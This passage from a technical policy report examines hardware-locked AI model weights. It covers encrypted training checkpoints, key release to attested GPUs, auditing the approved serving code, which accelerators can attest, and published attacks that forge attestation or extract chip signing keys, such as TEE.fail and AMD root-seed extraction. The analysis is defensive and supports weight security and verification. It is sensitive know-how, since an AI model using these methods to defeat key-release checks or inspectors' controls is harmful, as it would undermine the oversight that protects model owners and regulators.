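Encryption speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for checkpoints. In the illustrative run, the 12 TB checkpoint would need at least 66 B200s to hold it, since each has 183 GB of usable memory. If it were spread over 72 GPUs in nine servers, each GPU would hold 167 GB. If every GPU exported its share at 10 GB a second, the export would take about 17 seconds, or roughly 0.1% of the four hours between checkpoints. At 3.5 GB a second, the rate Asad and Grunseid give elsewhere for encrypted data moving into a GPU, it would take 48 seconds. The storage system would have to keep up, but the real run would have many more GPUs to share the work.

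Managing the key is harder. If each chip encrypted its shard so that only that chip could decrypt it, one broken chip would make the whole checkpoint useless. Replacement chips must be able to read what the old ones saved, so the chips must either share a key or get it from a key server. An inspector then has to be sure that no second key exists outside the system.

A chip also cannot distinguish weights from other numbers. Researchers need to see error rates, sample outputs and other measurements during training, and a malicious program could hide weights among them. The risk depends on how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, a 500 GB quantized copy of the model would get out in under six days. At ten kilobytes a second, it would take about 19 months. A strict limit on output would therefore help a great deal, but researchers would see much less of their own model.

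Somebody must also approve the code that runs inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's two highest security levels require this code to be specified in advance, audited and signed. That suits inference, where the same program can serve many models for a long time, but researchers change training code constantly. For training, it would be more practical to audit a small program that controls everything leaving the chips and let researchers change the rest freely. This small program would also have to cover fine-tuning, quantization and evaluation, since each of these produces another usable model.

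Finally, protection from "the first step" has to begin with the random starting weights. Otherwise the owner could do most of the training in plaintext, load the nearly finished model into the protected chips, and train it there for another week. The trusted program could prevent this by generating the starting weights itself and recording a hash of every checkpoint. Each time the run resumed, the program would check that the loaded checkpoint matched the last one saved. An inspector could then trace the finished model back through every checkpoint to its starting weights.

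If the hardware and the program both worked as intended, that chain would be good evidence that this training run left no plaintext behind. It wouldn't rule out a second run with the same code and data on chips outside the scheme, but the owner would have to pay for the training twice.

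## Releasing the key to an attested accelerator

Every machine that runs a locked model needs the data key, both when it first starts and after each restart. In practice, a program on a key server decides whether to release the key to a distant machine, perhaps many times a day and usually without a person involved. A mistake in that program's checks can therefore undo the encryption.

### One start-up of a locked model

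Suppose a developer has delivered an encrypted model to a customer's data centre, and the customer switches on a server to run it. The server has an H100 accelerator and a CPU that can isolate a virtual machine from the server's operator. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes a single protected domain covering both processors. The customer controls everything outside that domain, including the disks and the network.

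The GPU starts first and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so altered firmware won't load. A GPU in developer mode is a subtler problem because its debugging tools still work. Normally the driver accepts no work until software marks the GPU as ready, which should happen after attestation. In developer mode the mark is already set, as NVIDIA (2025) warns in its August release notes. A program that checked only for the mark could load the model onto a GPU that somebody was watching. Attestation identifies developer mode, and the GPU then fails attestation.

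The protected virtual machine now contacts the key server, which replies with a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once. The machine must include this number in its evidence. Otherwise, evidence recorded during an untampered start-up last month could pass as current, even if somebody had broken into the machine since.

The CPU's security hardware measures the virtual machine's software, and the GPU separately hashes parts of its own state. Hashing a GPU's entire state is impractical, so NVIDIA selected the registers and settings that matter most for security. It publishes reference values for each firmware and driver version. On servers that use eight Hopper GPUs together, NVIDIA also measures the switches that connect them. If any measured part has changed, the key server does not release the key. This can happen after a routine driver update as well as after an attack.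 Changes to parts that NVIDIA doesn't measure do not affect the hashes.

The protected program then generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key into the evidence, next to the challenge, before the hardware signs it. If the public key were sent alongside the signed evidence instead, the customer could replace it with its own. The key server would still receive genuine evidence, but it would encrypt the data key so that the customer could decrypt it. The customer might also try to pair one machine's CPU with a report from a GPU somewhere else. To prevent this, the virtual machine fetches the report over an encrypted session with the GPU it will use.

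The key server makes four main checks on what it receives.

| Check | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates lead back to the manufacturer | Software pretending to be a chip | An attacker signs with a key taken from a real chip |
| The manufacturer has not revoked them | Chips and firmware known to be compromised | The manufacturer doesn't know about the compromise yet |
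| The challenge is the one just issued | Replayed evidence | The server reuses challenges or fails to compare them |
| The measurements are on the approved list | Altered software | The list still includes an old version with a known flaw |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the last failure "bring your own vulnerable enclave". The attacker starts an old version that the owner once approved, receives the key normally, and uses the known flaw to extract the weights. They also warn that the checking code may have bugs. If it validates signatures incorrectly, an attacker can replace the approved program with a malicious one and still pass the check. Owners notice a wrongful refusal quickly because the model doesn't start, but a wrongful release can look like any other successful start-up in the log.

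The key server may delegate some or all of this checking. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, it forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which may consult verification services run by NVIDIA or Intel. If the evidence passes, the virtual machine receives a token and exchanges it for the key. NVIDIA also supplies a verifier that runs locally but still fetches revocation data and reference values from NVIDIA. These services are convenient for a company renting servers, but two governments using the lock to enforce an agreement would be relying on an American chip company every time the model started.

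If the checks pass, the virtual machine sends the server the wrapped data key that came with the model. The server unwraps it, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back. The customer can copy this reply from the network but can't read it. If the virtual machine crashes before opening the reply, the temporary private key is lost and the whole sequence starts again.

The weights still have to reach the GPU. In the process described by *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the virtual machine encrypts data for the GPU and places it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU then copies the data into its own memory and decrypts it. The virtual machine must therefore decrypt the stored weights before re-encrypting them for the GPU, so plaintext exists in two protected places, the virtual machine and the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also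 describe a design in which only the accelerator can obtain the key and the CPU passes along data it can't read, so an attacker has one fewer place to target.

If somebody tampers with the data in the bounce buffer, the GPU detects it and the transfer fails.

### Whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted

Several companies describe the accelerator's memory as encrypted. Corvex (2026), an AI infrastructure company, advertises "hardware-encrypted GPU memory" on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, and NVIDIA's article on AI factories refers to "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on the same generations.

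The H100 encrypts data on its way to and from the CPU but not in its own memory, where its computing engines work on plaintext. Hardware firewalls stop the CPU and neighbouring GPUs from reading the protected region of that memory, and the engines that can write outside the region have to encrypt what they write. NVIDIA considers the memory safe from common physical tools, such as interposers (devices inserted between two components to read the signals), because it is in the same package as the processor.

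The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU for servers, has its memory chips outside the package. NVIDIA states in the August 2025 release notes that this GPU encrypts its traffic with them. For the B200, the Blackwell chip for large AI systems, the notes mention encrypted transfers to the CPU but not encrypted memory. The B200's memory is inside the package, like the H100's, so it is probably unencrypted too. For the newer Vera Rubin racks, NVIDIA promises in *Confidential AI Solutions* to protect GPU memory, which could mean encrypting it or only blocking access to it.

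Blocking access may be enough against a customer who attacks through software, but not necessarily against one who has a laboratory and can open the package, because the weights inside are in plaintext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND wants TEEs to include protection against physical attacks at its two highest security levels.

### Where the key server runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key server. The most convenient is the key management service of the cloud company that also hosts the model. These services often have built-in support for releasing keys only to attested machines, so the owner has little to build.

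In their example, an attacker has compromised the administrator account of an owner on Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, along with the name of the key that protects them. The access policy allows only the attested program to decrypt, but the administrator can edit the policy, so the attacker adds a line allowing their own account to decrypt as well. The key service then decrypts the weights for the attacker, as it was designed to do under the new policy. The attacker hasn't broken any encryption, forged any attestation or touched the machine running the model.

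Anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the model, even if the policy is perfect. So can anyone who tricks or recruits one of those people. The cloud company also has network and physical access to the key service.

The owner can instead run a key server on its own machine, outside the cloud that hosts the model. An intruder in the cloud account can then no longer change the policy from there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, which seems too strong, since the owner's machine also has administrators. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that its design doesn't cover. Running the server separately also means the owner has to secure the connection between the two sites, protect the keys, and write code that validates attestations correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic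 consider the last two challenging engineering tasks.

The third place for the key server is inside the TEE, next to the program that runs the model. The TEE generates the key, which never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this option. The owner still has to build the key server securely, but no longer needs a connection to an outside server.

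Some TEEs have no permanent storage and no secret they can reliably regenerate, so a key held only in protected memory is lost when the machine restarts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping an enclave always running, which further complicates the engineering. Most owners would presumably also want a backup, since losing the key would make the encrypted model useless. The backup would be either a second copy of the key or a copy of the weights that the key doesn't protect, and an inspector would want to know about either kind.

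An owner worried about thieves can reasonably choose any of the three, depending on how much it trusts the cloud company and its own engineers. An inspector who suspects the owner has a stronger reason to prefer the TEE, because the other two let the owner, or a company the owner pays, control the access policy. The inspector would still need evidence that the TEE itself generated the key.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline by default. Staff or an automatic system would connect it only when a machine needed to decrypt the weights, so an attacker with stolen but valid credentials would be unable to request a key for most of the day. This suits a model that runs on a few machines. If a company had 1,000 machines and each restarted once a month, the key server would have to release a key about 33 times a day and would hardly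 ever be offline.

### Auditing the program that gets the key

Attestation identifies the approved program but can't establish that it is safe, so someone has to read the source code and confirm that the program uses the weights for inference and has no way to send them elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all the parties review the code. It can be public because the program is a general loader that contains no secrets and receives the model and the key from outside.

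Reading the source code is not enough, because the machine runs a compiled program and the key server checks the hash of a packaged image. Whoever compiles the code, or an intruder in the build system, could add lines that the auditors never saw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference, which showed build tools for enclaves being downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

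A reproducible build solves most of this. One party compiles the program and publishes the result, then the others compile the same source on their own machines and compare. If every byte matches, nobody added anything during compilation, unless they all used the same corrupted compiler. Ordinary builds often differ from one run to the next, for instance because the compiler inserts the date, so engineers have to remove these differences from every stage, including the final packaging. Where that isn't possible, auditors can use tools that compare the compiled program with its source, or the parties can adopt a program that a third party has built and checked.

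The auditors also have to check the software that the inference program depends on. This usually includes an operating system, a language interpreter and large libraries such as PyTorch, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs. They think a well-designed program might not need frequent changes, but every security fix to one of those libraries produces a new measurement that somebody has to review and approve.

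In NVIDIA's model, the parties agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network connections, logging rules and a key-release policy, without unrestricted access to each other's code. NVIDIA reserves source review and reproducible builds for deployments that need high assurance. This is sensible for a commercial contract, in which the model's owner supplies the software image and has no motive to steal its own weights. But NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against a malicious image supplied by the model provider, which is the threat an inspector checking on the owner faces. If she can't read the image's source and rebuild it, the image would give her very little assurance, however good its attestation.

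### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published a proposed standard for releasing keys, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A manifest is a document that accompanies the model, identifies its weights, lists the measurements of approved serving software, and specifies the evidence the hardware must provide. The model's builder signs it, as does a custodian, who runs the key server.

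The release follows the sequence described above, including the single-use challenge and the temporary key. WCM adds a rule that the key server accepts only manifests its operators have already registered with it. Otherwise, anyone could write a permissive manifest, sign it with their own keys and submit it with their request, and the signatures would be valid. WCM also requires the running program to renew its authorisation periodically.

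OPAQUE presents WCM as a way to protect models from customers. The two-signature requirement could also help an inspector if the custodian were a regulator or another body the builder doesn't control. The builder couldn't then approve new software for that key server on its own, although this wouldn't restrict any other copy of the model.

OPAQUE says it has carried out the exchange using an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers hosted on Azure and Google Cloud, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files, which is encouraging for auditors. The kit is only part of the serving program, so the owner would have to make the rest reproducible too.

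Outsiders can run only a much more limited version themselves. The public example runs both the key server and the customer in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. Siddique ran it twice with the same manifest, without a model or protected hardware. The server released the key when given the approved measurement and refused when given a different one, reporting that the measurement was not on the accepted list.

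The public test suite has 91 cases in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover manifest signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while the model is running, and the lineage of derived models. All 91 pass, but the tests of CPU evidence use made-up certificate authorities instead of the manufacturers' own, and no test checks a GPU's signature. Siddique calls the run a self-test of OPAQUE's own code, not an independent certification.

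The tests are therefore good evidence that the decision logic works, but not that a particular server keeps the weights secret. Mistakes in that logic could release keys to the wrong machines. Help Net Security recommends a separate test on the machine a builder plans to use, and notes that a valid signature doesn't rule out that an attacker made it with a key extracted from a chip.

### The cost during inference

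Attestation happens once per start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. Loading the model takes longer than usual because the weights cross an encrypted connection. If a model with a trillion one-byte weights were spread over eight GPUs, each GPU would load 125 GB. This would take about 36 seconds if all eight could load simultaneously at 3.5 GB a second, the speed Asad and Grunseid give for encrypted transfers.

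Once the model is running, the main slowdown comes from sending work to the GPU. Each instruction to start a calculation goes through the encrypted connection, which slows many small calculations more than a few large ones. NVIDIA measured the effect on its B300 accelerators with Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, protection reduced output per GPU by 2.0% to 7.5%, depending on how many requests the machine handled at once. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, it reduced output by 1.0% to 3.6%.

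These are the vendor's figures for its own product, from one model on one type of server. They also depend on recent improvements to the open-source inference programs SGLang and FlashInfer, which engineers adapted to run well in confidential mode. One change replaced timers that don't work in that mode. A developer with its own inference software might have to make similar changes to get similar results, and each new version would need another audit.

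*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) independently measured a very different system, a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B running inside an Amazon enclave that could use only CPUs. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 2.04 on the same number of processor cores without the enclave and 202 on an unprotected GPU. So the enclave itself slowed the model by about 10%, and most of the hundredfold gap with the GPU came from using CPUs.

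Schnabl and colleagues say in their summary that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but their own prices, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, give a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the price on the CPU without an enclave, which is $2.61. Adding the enclave roughly doubles that price because it needs a larger rented machine.

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on confidential GPUs might have an overhead as small as five times, but they didn't build one. NVIDIA's results suggest that this guess was too pessimistic. In the independent test on the hardware closest to NVIDIA's, Asad and Grunseid found a slowdown of 11% to 13% for most of their training runs on B200s. Inference involves less communication between GPUs than training, so a smaller slowdown is plausible. A slowdown of a few per cent would be a weak reason for an owner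 to refuse the lock.

### Use outside demonstrations

Companies already sell parts of this system. In March 2026, Corvex announced early availability of a product called Secure Model Weights, which lets a model's owner run inference on rented GPUs and check the machine before releasing the key. Its key exchange is designed to resist quantum computers, so that someone who records the start-up traffic today can't use it to recover the data key years later. Corvex claims that plaintext weights never enter the server's main memory, which would improve on the route Nertney described for the H100.

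CoreWeave, a large provider of rented AI computing, lets customers keep their encryption keys in their own key managers or HSMs. Its attestation service can supply the evidence a key server uses to decide whether to release a key. CoreWeave does not yet protect models while they are running, but it plans to do so on NVIDIA's Rubin systems, beginning with selected machines. It expects the first of these systems in the last quarter of 2026.

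Help Net Security reports that customers are asking AI laboratories for frontier models and insisting on running them on infrastructure the customers control, including clouds that must stay within one country. The announcements by OPAQUE, Corvex and CoreWeave don't establish whether any leading developer has agreed to supply a model this way with a hardware lock. If one did, the lock would have to protect the model from a customer who has the machines in its own building and unlimited time to try to break it.

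## Accelerators that cannot or do not take part

A key server can restrict only the accelerators that request a key from it. Many accelerators cannot attest, and others belong to people who don't want to join the scheme. The form in which these chips receive the weights determines what they can do with a model.

A stolen encrypted file is useless on such chips, however many exist, because the key server won't send them the key without an attestation.

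A chip that cannot attest can still run the model if the plaintext weights have leaked, during training or at any other time, because the weights themselves are not tied to particular hardware. Chips that can attest will also run leaked weights, since their owners can usually turn the protection off. In its B300 benchmark, for example, NVIDIA ran the same model on the same hardware with confidential computing off and on.

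A model trained entirely on non-participating chips was never locked. It has no data key, so an inspector who checked only keys would find nothing wrong.

Adding attestation to more types of chip therefore lets owners lock a model and still run it on more of their hardware, but it doesn't stop anyone from running leaked or never-locked weights.

### Which chips can attest in late 2026

NVIDIA is furthest ahead. Its H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing and shipped with the feature in July 2023, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the blogger elsiejang1's survey of accelerators used by American AI laboratories. Earlier NVIDIA GPUs, such as the A100, can't take part.

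Google has taken longer to support confidential computing on TPUs, its own AI chips. Google DeepMind's safety framework listed TPUs with confidential computing at its highest security level in May 2024, but a Google representative told a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs didn't yet support it, as elsiejang1 reports. By November 2026, Google had announced the TPU 8tx, a system that does. It uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, a training chip, but has an AMD host processor instead of Google's own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. Whether this silicon can take part therefore depends on the server it is in.

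According to AMD, the 8tx system verifies the TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. AMD says weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU, with "hardware isolation" while the TPU runs. That wording does not make clear whether the TPU's own memory is encrypted. Infobae's *Google presentó un chip de IA que protege los datos confidenciales* (2026) reports that a Google vice-president said the whole system undergoes remote attestation. However, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that important security details remain unpublished, and in mid-November Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the system as "coming soon".

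AMD's Instinct GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have only some of the needed protections, according to elsiejang1's reading of the public documentation. An Instinct GPU can join the protected area of an AMD processor over an encrypted link, but has no enclave of its own. Amazon can attest the software on a server before the weights are decrypted, but Trainium lacks the on-chip memory encryption that elsiejang1 credits to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's H100 also leaves its memory unencrypted and relies on blocking access to it. The next Trainium chip, Trainium4, is due in the second half of 2027, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*. Amazon has advertised its speed, memory and efficiency, but public evidence that the chip will support attestation is hard to find.

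In June, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, its own inference accelerator, designed with Broadcom, and planned the first deployment by the end of the year. The chip may have attestation and memory protection, both of which OpenAI had called for in accelerators two years earlier, but the announcement doesn't mention either.

| Accelerator | Attestation | Protection of weights in use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
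| NVIDIA A100 and earlier | No | No | Cannot take part |
| NVIDIA H100 to B300 | Yes | Host can't read the GPU's protected memory | Available |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Yes, according to NVIDIA | Promised | Servers on sale; confidential services only starting |
| AMD Instinct | Through the host processor | Encrypted link, no enclave on the GPU | Partial |
| Google Trillium and Ironwood TPUs | Only through a surrounding system | No on-chip memory encryption | Chips available |
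| Google TPU 8tx | Whole system, according to Google | Isolation while the TPU runs | Announced |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | Server software only | No on-chip memory encryption | Partial |
| Huawei Ascend 910A | Added by modified firmware | Host loses access before decryption | Research prototype |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Not stated | Not stated | First deployment planned for 2026 |

### The Huawei prototypes

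An agreement that included China would probably have to cover Huawei's Ascend accelerators. In *Ascend-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), at Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, added confidential computing to an Ascend 910A by changing its firmware, without new hardware. Their design trusts only the accelerator and treats the whole host as hostile, whereas NVIDIA's also needs a trusted CPU.

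The model's owner first establishes a secret key with the chip, which supplies a signed measurement of its firmware. The host copies the encrypted model into the chip's memory and tells the chip to run it. Before decrypting the model, the firmware cuts off the host's access to that memory. It also checks the list of operations it has received, because a hostile host could otherwise insert an instruction to copy the weights into the output. The chip then decrypts and runs the model, and encrypts the results before the host regains access to the part of memory that holds them.

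*GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, describes a later version that also covers training. They tested inference on models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. For the smallest model, protection added 16% to the running time with 50-token inputs but only 0.91% with inputs of about 2,000 tokens, where the model's own calculations take up more of the time. For the Llama models, which have seven billion weights or more, it generally added less than 0.1%. With protection, training a language model with 162 million weights took 0.16% longer.

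The overheads for the Llama models are far below the 1.0% to 7.5% that NVIDIA measured on the B300, but the comparison isn't fair because Dhar and colleagues ran one request at a time on a single chip. The 910A has 32 GB of memory, too little for a model with 70 billion weights. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 32 of these chips, which would have to encrypt everything they sent one another. The links between them carry 60 GB a second, while the prototype encrypts at most 6.1 GB a second. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that closing this gap would take dedicated encryption hardware, so firmware alone wouldn't be enough for a frontier model.

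The prototype also leaves the model's structure visible to the host and isn't designed to stop side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. The prototype is good evidence that an existing Chinese accelerator could support hardware-locked weights for small models.

### One model on three kinds of chip

Large developers rarely use only one type of accelerator. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on Trainium, Inferentia, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, according to elsiejang1.

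Suppose a developer wants to lock a model that it serves on 10,000 servers of equal capacity. Of these, 5,000 have NVIDIA B300s, 3,000 have confidential TPUs, and 2,000 have an accelerator that can't attest.

The developer could stop running the model on those 2,000 servers, but it would lose 20% of its capacity for that model. According to NVIDIA's figures, running the B300s in confidential mode reduces their output by no more than 7.5%. In a mixed fleet, excluding the chips that can't take part may therefore reduce output more than the encryption does. The developer could use the spare servers for less sensitive models, but someone would have to make sure that the locked model was never moved onto them when demand was high.

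It could instead accept plaintext on the 2,000 servers. Encryption would still protect the other 8,000, but a thief needs only one copy and would look for the easiest place to get it. Giving each type of chip its own data key wouldn't help, because every key would decrypt the same weights. An inspector could also no longer use the key server's log as a list of the machines that can run the model, since a machine with plaintext has no reason to request a key.

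The last option is to wrap the chips in another protected system. In the fallback design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an enclave on the server's CPU passes attestation, receives the key and connects to the unprotected accelerator. The host must then be unable to reach the accelerator's memory. As elsiejang1 notes, Pattern Labs and Anthropic admit that the design isn't completely secure and may be open to side-channel attacks.

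Google has built something similar for its Trillium TPUs. The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on users' private data inside a hardened platform. AMD-based TEEs isolate memory from the host, only signed code can run, and nobody can open a command session on the TPU machines. Each program must pass attestation before other programs will connect to it. Google built these safeguards to protect users' data, but many of them would also protect weights.

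A wrapper like this makes sense for a developer that runs its own data centres and mainly fears outside thieves, but it is less convincing when the host is the adversary. The Hacker News reports that programs in Google's system check one another's attestations against internal reference values, so Google decides what counts as approved. Google's cloud customers could not easily build their own version either, because Google's documentation, according to TechRadar, rules out attaching TPUs to its confidential virtual machines.

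### Chips already sold

A treaty would also have to deal with accelerators whose owners don't want to join. A cheat would need thousands of these chips to train a frontier model, but very few to run a leaked one. A single server with eight 80 GB A100s can hold a trillion-weight model stored at four bits per weight, which takes up 500 GB.

Governments could require attestation in every new accelerator. NVIDIA's products show that this is feasible, but a chip that can attest can also run plaintext weights with the feature turned off. Preventing that would require mandating hardware that blocks unapproved work, such as the supervising processor in a FlexHEG, which would take much longer. For on-chip metering, a related mechanism that counts a chip's calculations, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough chips have it.

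Meanwhile, the stock of chips keeps growing. According to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*, Amazon's cloud division says it installs an AI chip every 14 seconds, which is about 2.25 million a year. At that rate, Amazon alone would install another 3.4 million to 9 million during the development period. Many of these chips would be able to attest, but the mandate wouldn't apply to any of them.

Chips made before the mandate would gradually matter less for training. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year after the mandate, they would make up at most a sixteenth of the total after four years. Leaked weights would still be a problem, because one old server would be enough to run them.

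A registry would record who owns each chip and where it is. It could cover new sales immediately, but older chips would be harder to trace. Ansari points out that today's export controls provide no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale, or to detect diversion through other countries. If ten million accelerators were already in use and governments registered 99% of them, the 100,000 unregistered chips would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers. The registry would also have to list each chip's server, since a TPU's serial number alone might not reveal whether the chip was in a confidential system.

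Retrofits could bring some existing chips into the scheme. Dhar and colleagues retrofitted the 910A with only about 2,000 lines of code, but that chip already had a secret key set in its fuses and a small security module. A firmware update can't give a chip a trustworthy secret identity if the manufacturer didn't build one in. Owners would also have to install the new firmware, and one who planned to cheat could leave a few hundred chips out. Even an updated chip would still run plaintext weights unless the firmware blocked them.

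Inspected sites are the best of these remedies for old chips because they don't depend on hardware features. States could move their non-attesting accelerators into declared buildings, where inspectors would count them and monitor what went in and out. This applies the same approach as the developer's wrapper to a whole building, with someone other than the owner checking it.

The weakness is that accelerators could run in undeclared buildings. According to Ansari, infrared imaging can reveal large data centres by their heat, but power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and nobody has published the rate of false alarms. His example is BLOOM, an older open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Frontier training runs now use far more and would be difficult to hide. An eight-GPU server running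 a leaked model needs only around 10 kilowatts, which would be easy to miss in the electricity use of an ordinary office building.

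## How far hardware attestation can be trusted

A key server releases the data key to any machine whose signed reports pass its checks. This is safe only as long as nobody else can produce a chip's signature.

### The signing key in the chip

Each manufacturer gives its chips a signing key and certifies it, but the details differ. Schambach and colleagues explain that an NVIDIA GPU creates an attestation key when it starts and signs the public half with an identity key embedded in the device. On an Intel server, a small enclave supplied by Intel uses its own certified key to certify the keys that sign individual reports. An AMD processor computes its signing key from its firmware version and a secret number in its fuses, called the root seed. Old firmware therefore can't compute the key for a newer version.

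On the Blackwell systems that Asad and Grunseid tested, the verifier checks one report from the Intel CPU and one from the GPU. A valid signature on either report shows only that the signer had the signing key. Someone who copies a CPU's signing key can sign a report describing approved software on a protected machine while running something else on an ordinary one. The manufacturer's certificate still matches, so the key server releases the data key.

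### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) demonstrates an attack on current server processors from Intel and AMD. The attack uses an interposer to record the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory. It requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a host has both.

The equipment for the attack used parts from secondhand marketplaces and cost less than $1,000, which a hobbyist could afford. Projects that relied on TEEs had often argued that such attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000, a figure that goes back to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), which used a facility provided by the memory manufacturer SK Hynix.

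The attack works because server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. This weaker encryption lets the processors protect more memory. Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB, while the server version protects up to 1 TB.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that Intel certifies from Intel machines with every current security update. They could then sign false attestation reports for both of Intel's TEE technologies, SGX and TDX. They tried this on BuilderNet, which uses TDX to keep Ethereum transactions confidential while it assembles them into blocks. A dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected.

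They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a chat interface for a language model with no TEE protection at all. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own, so they didn't have to break a GPU. Normally, the software in the protected virtual machine prevents this by fetching the report directly from the GPU it will use. But an attacker with a stolen Intel key can falsely claim to be running that software. The researchers told SecurityWeek, in *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, that GPU attestation fails because it depends on the CPU's protected virtual machine. A key server that accepted any genuine Intel CPU with any genuine NVIDIA GPU could therefore send a model's data key to an unprotected machine.

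The results for AMD were narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, but they don't report obtaining AMD's attestation key, which AMD keeps in a separate security processor. The attack would still endanger a locked model if its data key passed through such a virtual machine.

### One validator and the key to everything

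Secret Network is a blockchain that runs programs on private data. It had a market value of about $57 million when Chuang and colleagues wrote about it. The machines that operate it, called validators, all share one master key, and each keeps a copy in an SGX enclave.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one validator's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which gave them access to the whole network's confidential data. They forged no attestation, though they could have used a stolen attestation key to enrol a false validator.

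A data key shared by thousands of accelerators has the same weakness, which has also undone copy protection for video. Suppose 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each receive the key, and each server independently has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a successful physical attack. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 12%, or about 22% with twice as many servers. These odds don't apply to a hostile host, which can choose one of its own servers and keep attacking it.

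Secret Network could at least protect future data with a new master key. A developer could also change its data key, but that wouldn't stop a thief who had already decrypted the weights from using them.

Splitting the model across servers would help a little. If nine servers each received only the key to their own ninth of the weights, an attacker would have to break into all nine to get all the weights. That could stop an intruder with a few minutes in the building, but a hostile host would only have to do nine times the work.

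### Older servers, and an attack without tools

Two related attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, reports that WireTap also cost under $1,000 and produced an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, compared with about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. The WireTap attackers used their key to join Secret Network's test network, which sent them its shared secret.

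Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so the attacker can read protected memory through the unprotected address. AMD had responded to BadRAM, an earlier version of this attack, by making its processors check for such overlaps at startup, but Battering RAM creates the overlap after that check.

These attacks require somebody to open the server, but Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware, which an administrator can often do remotely. With the root seed, the attacker can compute that chip's signing key for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released.

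AMD's usual exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover this case, because AMD designed its TEE to withstand a host running malicious software and firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the extraction in April 2026, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because the attack started from a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

That reply isn't convincing. After disclosing the flaw in 2021, AMD raised the firmware's version number so that verifiers could recognise and refuse vulnerable machines. Shen and Qin agree that this worked against the original flaw, but an attacker with the root seed can also sign for the new version number. The flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture, so existing Milan processors will always have it.

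Shen and Qin carried out the full attack only on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors to support the current form of the company's TEE. Newer generations have an extra firmware check that blocks the attack's first step, so a cautious owner could exclude Milan and keep using the newer processors.

A host may also be able to interfere with a protected virtual machine without stealing any key. Shen and Qin describe research by Takekoshi and colleagues, who injected code into one through configuration tables that the host supplies at start-up. The attested measurement didn't include those tables, so a genuine report could still omit the change. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates and new version numbers, but Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption in its current processors.

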